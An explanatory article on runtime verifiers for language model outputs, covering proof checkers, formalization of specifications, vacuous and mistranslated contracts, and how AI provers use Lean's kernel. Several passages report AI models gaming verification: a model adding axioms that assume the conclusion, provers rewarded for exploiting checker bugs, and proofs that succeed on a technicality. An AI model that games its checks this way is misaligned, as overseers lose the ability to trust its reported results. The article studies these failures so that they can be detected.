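# Runtime verifiers for language model outputs: proof checkers, domain validators, learned scorers and what each guarantees

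## What a runtime verifier is and what a guarantee consists of

A runtime verifier is a procedure that accepts, rejects or scores a particular output of a language model while the system is in service, before anyone uses that output. Language models need such checks because they generate text one token at a time by sampling from a learned probability distribution, and nothing in that procedure ensures that the finished text is true. The same model can write a correct proof and then an equally fluent proof that is invalid.

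The practice is older than language models. Computer scientists took it up in the 1980s to catch wrong results from ordinary software, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

Someone looking for two factors of 391 by hand would try 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 before finding that 17 goes in 23 times. Checking that 17 × 23 = 391 takes one multiplication. The person or program that proposes the two numbers is the generator, and the multiplication is the verifier. The specification is the exact statement of the property that an output must have to be accepted. If it requires only two whole numbers whose product is 391, then 1 × 391 passes, so it must also require that both numbers exceed 1. If the user wants prime factors, the specification must require that too, and one multiplication is no longer enough to check the answer.

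A verifier is sound if it never accepts an output that lacks the specified property, and complete if it accepts every output that has it. A verifier that checks factorizations of 391 by comparing only the last digit of the product is complete, because every correct answer passes. It is not sound, because it also passes 7 × 13 = 91, which is a false accept (a wrong output that the verifier accepts). A verifier that checks the whole product but requires the smaller factor first is sound but not complete. It rejects 23 × 17, which is a false reject (a correct output that the verifier rejects). Soundness alone is easy to achieve. Namjoshi and Zuck point out in *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* that a check that rejects everything is trivially sound.

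The false accept rate is the share of wrong outputs that pass, and the false reject rate is the share of right outputs that the verifier rejects. Both rates depend on which outputs the verifier receives. Only 4 of the 100 possible pairs of final digits multiply to a number ending in 1, so the lazy verifier has a false accept rate of about 4% on wrong answers with random final digits. The rate is close to 100% for a generator that has learned to match the last digit. A sound verifier has a false accept rate of zero for every generator, which is why people put so much effort into building one.

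When no output passes, the system can abstain, meaning it returns no answer. If a generator never produces a correct output, a system with a sound verifier will always abstain, which makes it useless but harmless.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

The answer 17 × 23 can be checked on its own, but other answers need to come with a certificate. A certificate is evidence that anyone can check without trusting whoever produced it.

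The standard example, which Namjoshi and Zuck work through, is sorting. A sorted list must be in order, which one pass over the list confirms. It must also contain exactly the entries of the original list; otherwise 2, 2, 2 would pass as the sorted form of 5, 2, 9. Checking this second condition from scratch is about as hard as sorting, but the sorting program can also output a certificate that records where each entry came from. For the output 2, 5, 9 the certificate is 2, 1, 3, because the first entry was second in the original list, the second was first, and the third was third. However long or complicated the sorting program is, the checker needs only one more pass to look up each position, compare the entries, and mark off the positions to make sure that none occurs twice.

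Namjoshi and Zuck give a general form in which a specification ψ is a relation between inputs x and outputs y. A validation function V takes x, y and extra evidence called a witness, w, and returns true or false. V is sound if (x, y) belongs to ψ whenever V(x, y, w) is true. It is complete if every pair in ψ has some w that makes V true. The definition of soundness doesn't mention the generator, so even a buggy or adversarial generator cannot get a wrong answer past a sound V, though it may fail to supply a witness for a right one.

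Some checks use randomness. *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) describes an early form, the program checker, which is an efficient randomized program that accepts or rejects another program's result. One problem it addressed was graph isomorphism, the question of whether two networks G and H are the same up to a renaming of their nodes. If the program answers "same" and supplies the renaming, the check is easy, because the checker can apply the renaming to G and compare the result with H (grant abstract, Grantome database).

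If the answer is "different", there is no renaming to apply, so the checker tests the program further. It tosses a coin to pick G or H, shuffles the names of the nodes in the chosen network, and runs the program on G and the shuffled copy. If G and H differ, a correct program outputs "same" exactly when the copy came from G. If G and H are the same, the copy contains no information about the coin toss, so any program, even one designed to deceive the checker, gives the expected output only half the time. A wrong "different" therefore passes k rounds with probability 2⁻ᵏ, which for twenty rounds is less than one in a million. This bound holds for every pair of networks because the probability depends only on the checker's coin tosses.

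Checking is not always this easy, and it tends to be harder when the answer is negative. A route that visits every node of a network once proves that such a route exists. To prove that none exists, one could list all the routes and show that each fails, but the list may be enormous, and it must also be proved complete. Namjoshi and Zuck suggest converting the question into a logical formula and certifying the answer with a step-by-step proof that nothing satisfies the formula, though this proof can be far longer than the formula. *Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000) shows a more general result in theory, that every computation has a short certificate of its correctness, given either an idealized source of randomness or a new assumption about which problems are hard.

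### From proof-carrying code to proof-carrying output

The same division of labor works for programs from untrusted sources. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* describes a code consumer, such as an operating system, that publishes a safety policy, a formal statement of what foreign code may do. The code producer writes a program, proves that it obeys the policy, and sends the program and proof together. The consumer validates the proof once and can then run the program any number of times without further checks.

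A producer gains nothing by forging a proof. The consumer uses the code it received to compute the logical statement that a proof must establish, then checks the enclosed proof against that statement, without relying on signatures or reputation. A proof taken from another program will normally fail this check because it proves something else. If an attacker alters the code and proof together so that validation still succeeds, the altered code still obeys the policy.

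In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) tried the method on four packet filters, small programs that select which network messages an application receives. Their theorem prover, which they call a toy, took about 5 to 10 seconds to produce a proof when it needed no human help. Checking a proof took between 0.8 and 2.4 milliseconds, and the proof checker was about five pages of C code.

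The checker's five-page length matters more than its speed because the checker is part of the trusted base. The trusted base of a guarantee is the software, hardware and human-written statements that must be right for the guarantee to hold. Here it also includes the routine that computes the statement to prove, the safety policy with its formal description of the processor, and the processor itself. It does not include the theorem prover, because a bug there can lead to a missing proof or one that fails validation but cannot let an unsafe program into the kernel. A suspicious user can also read a short checker or rewrite it from scratch. Larger checking tools have bugs too, and Namjoshi and Zuck recommend running the same certificate through several of them.

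*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) applies the scheme to the outputs of AI systems and calls it proof-carrying output. An authority publishes a predicate φ, a yes-or-no test that a machine can always complete, over signed inputs x and an output y. The pair complies if φ(x, y) = 1. The AI system returns y with a machine-checkable proof of compliance. Before acting on y, the recipient must run an independent validator. The recipient also records a cryptographic commitment to the query, the specification, the output, the proof, the validator's version and the time in an append-only ledger before acting. The proof stays private until an audit. Avni and colleagues built working versions for tax computation, the compliance of autonomous vehicles and the transparency of recommendations.

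The ledger makes people accountable because they cannot later deny which output they relied on or backdate the proof. It does not make the output more correct, and the proof covers only what φ covers. Avni and colleagues exclude free prose, which is a good part of what people ask language models for. They also exclude the authenticity of the inputs and the correctness of the specification, so a proof can establish that a tax bill follows from the declared income under the published rules even if the declared income is false.

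### What no checker can decide

Verification has a hard limit when the output is itself a program. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that no general method can decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless the property holds for all programs or for none.

No method can decide, for every program, whether it ever prints 42. Suppose one could. Take any program M and write a new one that runs M with its output suppressed and then prints 42. The new program prints 42 if and only if M finishes, so the method would also decide whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing had already shown to be impossible. Rice's result covers all such properties. It doesn't rule out special methods that work on particular cases, as Rice remarked, and it doesn't apply to checking the answer to a calculation like 17 × 23.

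One way designers can work within this limit is to narrow the property. The policy for packet filters requires every jump in the program to go forward, so the program cannot loop and must finish. Anyone can confirm this from the program's text, but the policy also rejects filters that loop harmlessly.

A verifier can require a certificate. For example, a generator that claims its program finishes can be required to supply a number of steps, and the checker runs the program for that many steps to see whether it finishes. No method computes the number for every program that finishes, as Namjoshi and Zuck note, but checking a proposed number is routine. The generator now has the hard task of finding the number, and if it fails, the checker rejects the claim instead of wrongly accepting it.

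A verifier can also return "unknown". *RVLLM* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this when checking model outputs against rules written by experts. One of its rules comes from Singapore's rapid transit law, which forbids chewing gum on railway premises. In the paper's example, a passenger chews gum on a train, and the gum lands on a stranger's shirt. The passenger has broken the rule, but the text doesn't say whether the stranger was also chewing gum, so the framework records "unknown" for the stranger instead of assuming "false". Someone must still decide whether the system lets unknown cases through, which gives up soundness, or blocks them, which gives up completeness.

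### The parts of a guarantee

Every guarantee about a verifier fits one form:

*Under assumptions A, an accepted output has property P, either always or with probability at least 1 − δ over the stated cases.*

δ (delta) is the chance of failure that the user will tolerate. A guarantee has four parts: the assumptions, the property, the strength and the cases covered. A claim that omits any of them is hard to rely on.

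For the packet filters, the assumptions are that the trusted base is correct and that the kernel starts each filter in the agreed state, with a valid packet address and a packet of at least 64 bytes. The property is that the filter reads only the packet and its own scratch memory, writes only to the scratch memory, leaves reserved registers alone, and finishes. The strength is "always", and the cases are all packets. The property doesn't cover whether the filter selects the right packets, so a filter meant for one network's traffic could let in another's and still have a valid proof.

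The assumptions behind a guarantee need the closest reading. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) studies systems in which a language model translates a question into a formula and a logic solver decides the formula. The paper assumes that the formula is faithful to the question, that the solver is correct, and that the checker accepts a certificate only for a correct verdict. Under these assumptions, the verdict answers the question. If the translation is wrong, the certificate is still valid, but only for the formula. The certificate also doesn't cover the sentence in which the model reports the verdict to the user.

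A false accept rate of 1% does not mean that 99% of accepted outputs are right, because that share also depends on how often the generator is right. Suppose the generator is right once in 1,000 attempts. Of 1,000 outputs, the verifier accepts about 10 wrong ones and, at best, the single right one, so about ten in eleven accepted outputs are wrong. Converting an error rate to the form above therefore also requires an assumption about the generator. The error rate can also vary with the kind of case, so a rate measured on simple tax returns is no evidence about complicated ones.

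A runtime verifier's guarantee covers only the output it checked. If it accepts 17 × 23 as a factorization of 391, that is no evidence that the model will factor the next number correctly. A model that factors 99 numbers in 100 correctly may also have failed on the one being checked. A guarantee about the model itself is harder to establish because it would have to cover outputs that nobody has seen yet. Zhang and colleagues observe that methods for proving properties of neural networks mostly suit simpler architectures and struggle to scale to modern models, while benchmark tests cover only the cases in the benchmark. Statistical methods can bound how often a model errs, but they require additional data and assumptions.

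The smaller claim also takes much less work to establish. Namjoshi and Zuck report that proving a 1,000-line compiler transformation correct for all inputs took roughly 10,000 lines of proof and more than a person-year. Making such a transformation produce a certificate on every run took 200 additional lines and three person-weeks. However, a fault that a full proof would have exposed in advance now appears in use, as a rejected output when someone needs an answer.

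### The families of verifier

Proof assistants, such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, mechanically check proofs written in a formal language. Logic solvers decide whether a set of formulas can be true together, and so whether an answer is consistent with written rules. Program checks compile, run or analyze code that a model wrote. Domain validators apply the rules or models of one field, such as a schema for a data record, a simulator for a plan or a dosage rule for a prescription. Policy checks compare an action that an AI agent is about to take, such as making a payment or deleting a file, with rules on what the agent may do. Learned verifiers are trained models that score or judge outputs, including language models that judge other models' answers.

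## Stating the property and translating the output into checkable form

A language model writes sentences, and most verifiers cannot check sentences. A logic solver needs a formula, a proof assistant needs a formal statement, and a program test needs an input and an expected result. Learned verifiers are the exception, because they score prose directly. Formalization is the translation of a natural-language question, rule or answer into a formal language that a machine can check. The procedure has five steps:

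1. Pick out the claims in the output that a machine can check.
2. Write the specification.
3. Translate the output into the terms of the specification.
4. Test the translation.
5. Have a person approve what the tests leave open.

### The refund rule

Suppose a shop uses a language model to answer customers. Under the shop's policy, a refund is due if the request comes within 30 days and the item is unopened, or if the item is defective. A customer wants to return a kettle, and the model drafts a reply: "Sorry the kettle didn't suit you. You bought it on 3 March and wrote to us on 2 April, which is within 30 days, and the box is still sealed, so we'll refund you."

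The apology contains nothing to check. The shop can compare the dates with its order records, and a program can count the days between them. No program can tell whether the box is sealed, so the shop must either believe the customer or inspect the kettle. The verifier checks the last claim, that a refund is due given the other facts.

For the specification, let d be the number of days from purchase to request. Let u be true if the item is unopened, f true if it is defective, and R true if a refund is due. The rule is then

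R ⇔ (d ≤ 30 ∧ u) ∨ f

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and ⇔ means "exactly when". The reply translates to d = 30, u = true and f = false, with R = true as the claim to check. The right-hand side is (30 ≤ 30 ∧ true) ∨ false, which is true, so the promise of a refund is correct. Setting f to false is already an assumption, since the customer may simply not have mentioned a defect.

Writing even this short formula requires choices that the policy doesn't specify. The formula replaces the policy's "if" with "exactly when". Read literally, "if" doesn't exclude refunds in other cases, so a verifier using that reading could never reject a promise to pay one. The policy also gives no starting point for "within 30 days". The formula counts from purchase only because d is defined that way, in an English sentence outside the solver's input.

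The shop needs to translate its policy only once, so a person can check that translation carefully. The values of d, u and f change with every reply, and nobody will review them all. The shop can more safely take the dates from the order database and compute d in ordinary code, so that the model extracts only what the customer wrote about the item. A new mathematical question, however, brings a new statement that needs its own review.

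### Why a clean verdict can be wrong

Suppose the translator writes d < 30 instead of d ≤ 30. For the kettle, the right-hand side becomes (30 < 30 ∧ true) ∨ false, which is false, so the verifier rejects a correct reply. No error message appears, because the formula is well formed and the solver has evaluated it correctly.

Now suppose the translator counts the days from delivery, and another item arrives five days after purchase. A request 33 days after purchase gives d = 28, so the verifier accepts a refund that the policy doesn't allow. In both cases a solver could supply a valid certificate, but only for the formula it received. Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Sequent-Prover* that omitting a premise or reversing an implication can also lead to a valid result about the wrong problem.

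A correct verdict is weak evidence that the translation is correct. Refund requests from day 0 to day 60, with the item opened or unopened and defective or working, make 244 possible cases. The formulas with d < 30 and d ≤ 30 differ in only one of them, an unopened, working item on day 30, so a shop could process many refunds before anyone noticed the mistake. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) analyzes the general problem that no score based on the verdict alone can distinguish a wrong formula from a reference formula when both produce the same verdict.

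### Vacuous, weakened and mistranslated specifications

A vacuous specification rules nothing out. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looks for two forms of it in the contracts that language models write for Rust programs. A contract has a precondition P, which limits the inputs, and a postcondition Q, which the outputs must satisfy. The verifier Verus tries to prove that the program produces an output satisfying Q for every input that satisfies P. The contract is vacuous if P is always false, because there are no inputs to consider, or if Q is always true, because every output passes.

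Contradictory assumptions have the same effect. Suppose the shop adds a rule that nobody can find a defect without opening the box (f ⇒ ¬u), and an order record lists an item as both defective and unopened. These assumptions contradict each other, and any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a solver could prove both that a refund is due and that it isn't. Ganguly and colleagues guard against this by counting a claim as proved only if the assumptions are consistent and adding the claim's negation makes them contradictory.

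A weakened specification omits something the user wanted. In an example from *VerusEval*, a function should return a shortest list from a collection. The generated contract required the result to have the minimum length but did not require it to belong to the collection. Verus accepted the program even though the contract permits the answer [9] for a collection containing [1, 2] and [3].

A prover can check for such gaps if there is a trusted reference contract with precondition P₀ and postcondition Q₀. The generated contract is at least as strong as the reference if P₀ ⇒ P and Q ⇒ Q₀, and at least as weak if P ⇒ P₀ and Q₀ ⇒ Q. They are equivalent if all four implications hold. In the list example, Q ⇒ Q₀ fails because [9] satisfies Q but not Q₀.

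A mistranslated specification may be too strict, too loose, or too strict in some cases and too loose in others. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) lists common errors, such as "some" in place of "all", a reversed implication, or a condition with the wrong scope. A scope error in the refund rule would give d ≤ 30 ∧ (u ∨ f), which would deny a refund for every defective item after day 30.

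### How often models translate faithfully

Early results were poor. Huang and Deng cite a 2022 measurement by Wu and colleagues in which a strong model perfectly formalized 38 of 150 randomly chosen statements, or about 25%.

Kim and colleagues tested two models from 2025, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 303 problems in first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some". Each problem had several premises in English and a conclusion that might be true, false or uncertain. The model translated the premises into Lean as axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof, and then tried to prove the conclusion or its negation. When a model wrote the translation and proof together, 87% to 99% of its outputs compiled, meaning Lean processed them without an error. Compilation shows that the proved statement follows from the axioms, but not that the axioms match the English.

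The study checked whether models distorted translations to make proofs succeed. In one test, a model had to prove a conclusion true and, in a separate run, prove it false. If the premises are consistent and translated faithfully, at most one of these proofs can succeed. The models mostly reported failure instead of forcing the wrong proof, and many of the exceptions came from faulty problems in the datasets. Kim and colleagues found no evidence of systematic gaming in this setting, but they warn that their signals could miss some unfaithful translations.

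The results were worse when one stage wrote the translation and another had to prove it without changing it. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. Of the 105 additions that the study classified, 59 assumed the conclusion. Comparing the two stages' code exposes such additions. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms, but it made errors in the first stage that this comparison could not reveal. In one problem, a premise was about a win at a place, while the conclusion was about a win at an event held there. The model translated the premise as if it were about the event, which made the premise identical to the conclusion and the proof trivial.

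*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models write specifications for programs. Each model was asked to write a precondition and a postcondition for Verus for each of 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. A specification counted as correct only if it gave the right result on every test case, including many that the model had not seen. Each attempt was limited to $2.50 and 75 minutes. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open-source models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%. Because the tests cover only some of the possible inputs, a specification can pass them all and still be wrong.

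Models that can solve a problem often fail to specify it correctly. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written an incorrect specification and for which they could also grade ordinary code. The model solved 153 of them in Python. A correct program is therefore little evidence that the model's specification for the same problem is right.

*VerusEval* covers cases where a model writes both a program's contract and the proof that the program satisfies it. Wang and colleagues collected 13,716 files across 762 tasks, each holding a program, a generated contract and a proof. Of the files that Verus accepted, only 42.3% also passed a check for vacuity, a set of test cases and a comparison with a reference contract. Some of the other 57.7% may still be correct, because the prover may fail to establish an equivalence that holds, and the reference may be faulty.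 The test cases rejected 23.6% of the accepted files, and these rejections are firmer evidence because each comes with a concrete input.

### Erdős problem 124

A translation can also be faithful to a sentence that doesn't express what its author meant. In *Formalization of Erdős problems*, the mathematician Boris Alexeev describes giving several of Paul Erdős's open problems to an AI prover called Aristotle one night. By morning, it had proved problem 124 in Lean. The formal statement came from an open library of problems that Google DeepMind maintains.

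Nguyễn (2025) shared the news on a forum for Lean users on 30 November 2025, in a thread titled *Erdos 124 AI Solution*. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on Lean, replied that someone first had to confirm that the formal statement was right. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs Erdős's problems, then explained that Erdős had posed two versions. The proof was correct and settled the 1997 version, but it did not appear to apply to the harder version in the original 1996 paper.

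Alexeev thinks Erdős probably intended a different formulation from the one Aristotle solved. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao explaining that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion, a known result. Tao called the solved problem a "weaker version". The Lean translation mistakenly added a hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it, so the problem was easy because of the omission in the English statement.

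*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes the DeepMind library, classifies errors by where they enter. A translation error occurs when the informal statement is accurate and explicit but the formal one doesn't match it. In problem 480, for example, someone wrote m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0, and Aristotle found a counterexample that depended on the slip. In other cases the informal statement omits a condition. Problem 56 has a known counterexample with a parameter equal to 212, but Aristotle found a trivial one with parameters as small as 2, because the statement lacked a hypothesis that mathematicians had taken for granted. An error can also lie in the source, as in problem 124. Comparing the formal statement with the informal one cannot reveal a source error, so someone has to know what the author meant to ask.

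Tao has since listed ways in which a Lean certificate can be unsatisfactory or worthless when an AI wrote it without supervision from a Lean expert:

- The proof may add axioms beyond Lean's standard three, or rely on malicious metaprogramming, which is code that manipulates how Lean processes the proof.
- The formal statement may contain a subtle error that allows a proof on a technicality. Tao considers this a particular risk when an AI also wrote the statement.

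Software can look for extra axioms. Detecting an error in the statement requires a comparison with something outside Lean.

### Testing the translation

The most direct test is to run the specification on cases with known answers. In the refund example, every item arrives five days after purchase. The table compares the intended rule with three mistranslations, and its first column counts days from purchase.

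| Request | Intended rule | d < 30 | Days from delivery | d ≤ 30 ∧ (u ∨ f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10, unopened, working | Due | Due | Due | Due |
| Day 30, unopened, working | Due | Not due | Due | Due |
| Day 33, unopened, working | Not due | Not due | Due | Not due |
| Day 90, opened, defective | Due | Due | Due | Not due |

Every case exposes exactly one of the errors, except the ordinary case on day 10, which exposes none. Good tests therefore include cases at the rule's boundaries, requests that the shop should refuse, and impossible inputs. For example, the refund formula grants a refund for an unopened item when d = −4, so the shop must separately require that the request comes no earlier than the purchase.

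Agarwal and colleagues test whether a specification accepts valid inputs and correct outputs and rejects invalid inputs and incorrect outputs. Many of the rejection tests come from inputs that competitors wrote to break each other's programs. With only the acceptance tests, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6% instead of 57.8%.

Tests find only the errors that someone thought to test for. In *VerusEval*, the prover could show equivalence to the reference for only 63.2% of the accepted files that passed the test cases. If people misread the policy when they write the expected answers, the tests will confirm that misreading. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), a proposed workflow for reasoning about programs, therefore lets a user review the generated tests along with the formal specification.

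Another remedy is to translate the sentence several times independently and compare the results. Two formulas A and B are equivalent if ¬(A ⇔ B) has no solution, which a logic solver can check. For the versions with d ≤ 30 and d < 30, the solver returns d = 30, u = true, f = false. This example is more useful than a warning that the translations differ, because a shop manager who can't read logic can still decide whether a customer in that situation should get a refund.

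Agreement between two translations is weaker evidence than it looks, because their errors may not be independent. If they were independent and each translation were wrong one time in ten, both would be wrong only one time in a hundred. But an ambiguous phrase that misleads a model once may well mislead it again. The solver also compares only the formulas, so someone must compare the definitions of the symbols. If one translator defines d as days from purchase and another as days from delivery, both may write R ⇔ (d ≤ 30 ∧ u) ∨ f, and the solver will find the formulas identical.

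In back-translation, a model turns the formula back into English. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) also has a model translate the new English into a second formula and a solver compare the two formulas. Rules that failed this comparison showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as rules that passed, according to a separate check of whether the texts implied each other. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) applied a similar loop to 144 software requirements. The formulas matched for 135 of them at first and for all 144 after one round of repair.

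A perfect score on this test shows that the translation is stable, but not that it is faithful to the policy. If "within 30 days" in the policy is mistranslated as d < 30, that formula becomes "in fewer than 30 days" and then d < 30 again, so the two formulas match. The test can miss any error in the first translation that the later steps preserve. A person who compares "in fewer than 30 days" with the original policy is much more likely to notice the error.

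### Restricting the language

Some systems reduce the room for error by accepting only a controlled natural language, a restricted form of English in which each permitted sentence has a fixed formal meaning. *Visored* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents one for mathematics. Proofs consist of sentences that follow set patterns, such as those beginning with "Let", "Assume" or "Then". Visored rejects any sentence outside these patterns and shows where it failed, so the model can rewrite it.

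Visored also rejects expressions that might have no meaning. It accepts 1/x only if it can establish that x ≠ 0. This addresses what Zhai and colleagues call "silent semantic drift", in which a formal statement compiles but no longer matches the prose. Drift can come from details that readers normally fill in, such as whether a number is whole or how a library defines 1/0. After accepting a proof, Visored can convert it to Lean by fixed rules.

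The system is an early prototype for school-level mathematics. Zhai and colleagues developed and evaluated it on the same 244 problems, so their results show what the language can express but not how well it would handle new problems. The files that define the permitted sentences also become part of the trusted base. More importantly, someone still has to rewrite free prose in the controlled language. Even if a shop defined "within 30 days of purchase" and "within 30 days of delivery" precisely, a model could still choose the wrong phrase.

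*FOL-Proof* (2026) leaves the original sentence unchanged and uses fixed linguistic rules to derive its possible readings. The system certifies a model's formula if the formula is equivalent to at least one of these readings, and abstains when the check is inconclusive. The certificate depends on the assumption that every derived reading is legitimate.

This catches formulas that no reading supports, but it doesn't choose among the readings. For example, the 30-day limit in "A refund is due if the request comes within 30 days and the item is unopened or defective" may or may not apply to defective items. If the system derives both readings, it will certify either formula. As *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) notes, an ambiguous sentence may not correspond to any single formal statement. The shop then has to decide whether the limit applies to defective items.

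### What a person has to approve

Of these remedies, only expert review can catch an error in the source, provided the expert knows what the source was meant to express. For a benchmark of 68 conjectures, Epoch AI used an automatic pipeline to formalize 17 problems that had no formal statement, and Bloom checked each formalization against the original.

Expert review also misses errors. Every contribution to the DeepMind library must pass review by people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics. The maintainers also run provers on the statements, since an unexpectedly easy proof or disproof often points to a mistake, and they have fixed 291 unfaithful statements in all. A later audit of 100 statements from a released version still found at least 14 unfaithful ones. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning without becoming easier, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were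 weaker than intended. Weaker statements are the dangerous kind for a verifier because a valid proof of one could earn credit for the intended claim, which nobody had proved.

Reference specifications need the same scrutiny. Wang and colleagues selected 61 of their 762 reference contracts for review and found likely defects in 36. One contract lacked a guarantee. After the researchers restored it, 10 of the 11 generated files that had failed the comparison were equivalent to the reference.

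A language model can serve as a cheap first reviewer of specifications, but it can't replace a human reviewer. When Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge specifications it had written, it approved 49 of the 191 that tests had shown to be wrong, a false accept rate of about 26%.

Reviewers can check a formula more easily when it comes with concrete cases. A manager may approve d ≤ 30 without asking whether the count starts at purchase or delivery. The question is harder to overlook when a kettle is bought on 1 March, delivered on 6 March and returned unopened on 3 April, which is 33 days after purchase but 28 after delivery. The manager may then find that the policy itself needs rewriting. Similarly, after several attempts to formalize Erdős problem 978, mathematicians added the missing hypotheses to the informal problem as well.

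## Checking a proof with a proof assistant

Once people have agreed on a formal statement, a proof assistant can check a proof of it without further human judgment. The examples below use Lean, the language of the largest AI-written proofs of 2026. Leonardo de Moura created Lean in 2013 at Microsoft, where engineers used such tools to show that software had no bugs. He told Superinteressante (*Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*) that doing so cost ten times as much as writing the software, so it was worthwhile only in critical areas such as cryptography. A nonprofit, the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), now develops the language.

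### How a kernel checks a proof

In most programming languages, every value has a type. The number 17 has the type "whole number", and a compiler rejects a program that multiplies 17 by a word. Lean applies the same idea to mathematics by treating each proposition as a type and each proof of it as a value of that type. To check a proof, Lean checks that the value has the type its author claims.

Under this scheme, proofs are ordinary pieces of data:

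- A proof of P ∧ Q is a pair that holds a proof of P and a proof of Q.
- A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q.
- A proof that something holds for every whole number n is a function that takes n and returns a proof for that n.
- False is a type with no values, so it should have no proof. Every proposition follows from a proof of False, so a single one, built without extra assumptions, shows that the checker is unsound.

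Here is a short theorem in Lean. It states that if P and Q both hold, then Q and P both hold.

```lean
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

In the statement on the first line, P and Q are any two propositions, h is a proof of P ∧ Q, and the goal, Q ∧ P, follows the last single colon. The word `by` introduces a list of tactics, which are commands that build a proof step by step. The tactic `constructor` splits the goal into two smaller goals, Q and P. The next line proves Q with the right half of h, and the last line proves P with the left half.

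The tactics produce a proof term, a single expression that contains the whole proof:

```lean
fun P Q h => And.intro h.right h.left
```

The kernel, the small part of Lean that decides whether a proof is valid, works on this expression and ignores the tactics. It computes the expression's type in four steps:

1. By assumption, h has the type P ∧ Q.
2. Therefore h.right has the type Q, and h.left has the type P.
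3. `And.intro` takes a proof of any A and a proof of any B and returns a proof of A ∧ B. Here it receives proofs of Q and P, so its result has the type Q ∧ P.
4. The whole expression is a function that takes P, Q and h and returns a proof of Q ∧ P. The theorem declares exactly this type, so the kernel accepts.

If the author had written the two halves in the other order, step 3 would give P ∧ Q. That proposition is true, but the theorem states a different one, so the kernel would reject the proof.

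Comparing types can also require calculation. The simplest proof of an equation states that something equals itself, so it has a type such as 391 = 391. To accept it as a proof of 17 × 23 = 391, the kernel must multiply 17 by 23 and check that the two types match. For speed, Lean does arithmetic on large numbers with GMP, an ordinary software library, so GMP becomes part of the trusted base.

The kernel also processes definitions of new types. For example, the definition of the whole numbers lists two ways to construct a number: take zero, or take the successor of an existing number. The kernel generates the rule for proof by induction from this list. A malformed definition could produce a false rule, so the kernel has to check definitions as carefully as proofs. Several of the failures of 2026 arose in the processing of type definitions.

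Tactics can be far more complicated than the kernel. Slides by Lean FRO (2026) describe the tactic `grind`, which collects known facts, merges equal terms and runs several reasoning engines together. But tactics stay outside the trusted base, like the theorem prover in proof-carrying code. The September 2026 release notes, *Lean 4.34.0* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), include a fix for a case where `grind` built a proof that the kernel rejected. A language model that writes proofs is also outside the trusted base, so a sound kernel will reject its invalid proofs.

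### How AI provers use the kernel

In an AI prover, a language model writes the tactics instead of a person. The Peterman Post's *Creator of Lean* dates the breakthrough to 2024, when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by treating proof in Lean as a kind of game.

Current provers work in a loop. The model writes a proof, Lean compiles it, and the model reads any error messages and tries again. Suppose a model's first attempt at `swap` gives `h.left` for the first goal. Lean reports the line and the mismatch, which is that `h.left` proves P but the goal is Q. The model can then correct only that line. The loop ends when Lean accepts a proof. If the budget runs out first, the system abstains.

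A prover can also run many attempts in parallel. Mistral, a French AI company, does this with its prover Leanstral, and describes Lean as "a perfect verifier". With a perfect verifier, the number of failed attempts would not affect how far an accepted proof can be trusted. But repeated attempts are also an efficient way to search for bugs in the checker, and a model rewarded only for acceptance gets the same reward for exploiting a bug in Lean as for a real proof.

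General-purpose models have become good at writing formal proofs. Stérin (2026), in *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 the 260 lemmas behind a Rocq proof about the busy beaver problem, which asks how long a small Turing machine can run before it stops. The model proved 258 of them with no human input beyond the prompt. It may have seen the existing human proofs in training, but 70% of its proofs were shorter than the originals, so it did more than copy them.

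Companies have since produced much larger proofs. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, and Kevin Buzzard had a five-year project to formalize the proof in Lean. AI completed the formalization in 11 days. De Moura recalls that months earlier, in April 2026, Buzzard had laughed when people asked whether AI would help. The security company Trail of Bits, in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, puts Anthropic's formalization at 13 million lines of Lean.

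Formalizing a known theorem mainly adds certainty. The machine check matters more for a proof of an open problem, because it may be the only check anyone can make. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. De Moura told Superinteressante that the proof is hundreds of thousands of lines long and that members of the Lean community rechecked it with checkers they had built themselves. The proof passed those checks. Mathematicians still dispute whether the formal statement answers the original question, and no proof checker can settle that dispute.

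In October, OpenAI followed with 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Only some have Lean proofs, so readers have to check the others for errors by hand.

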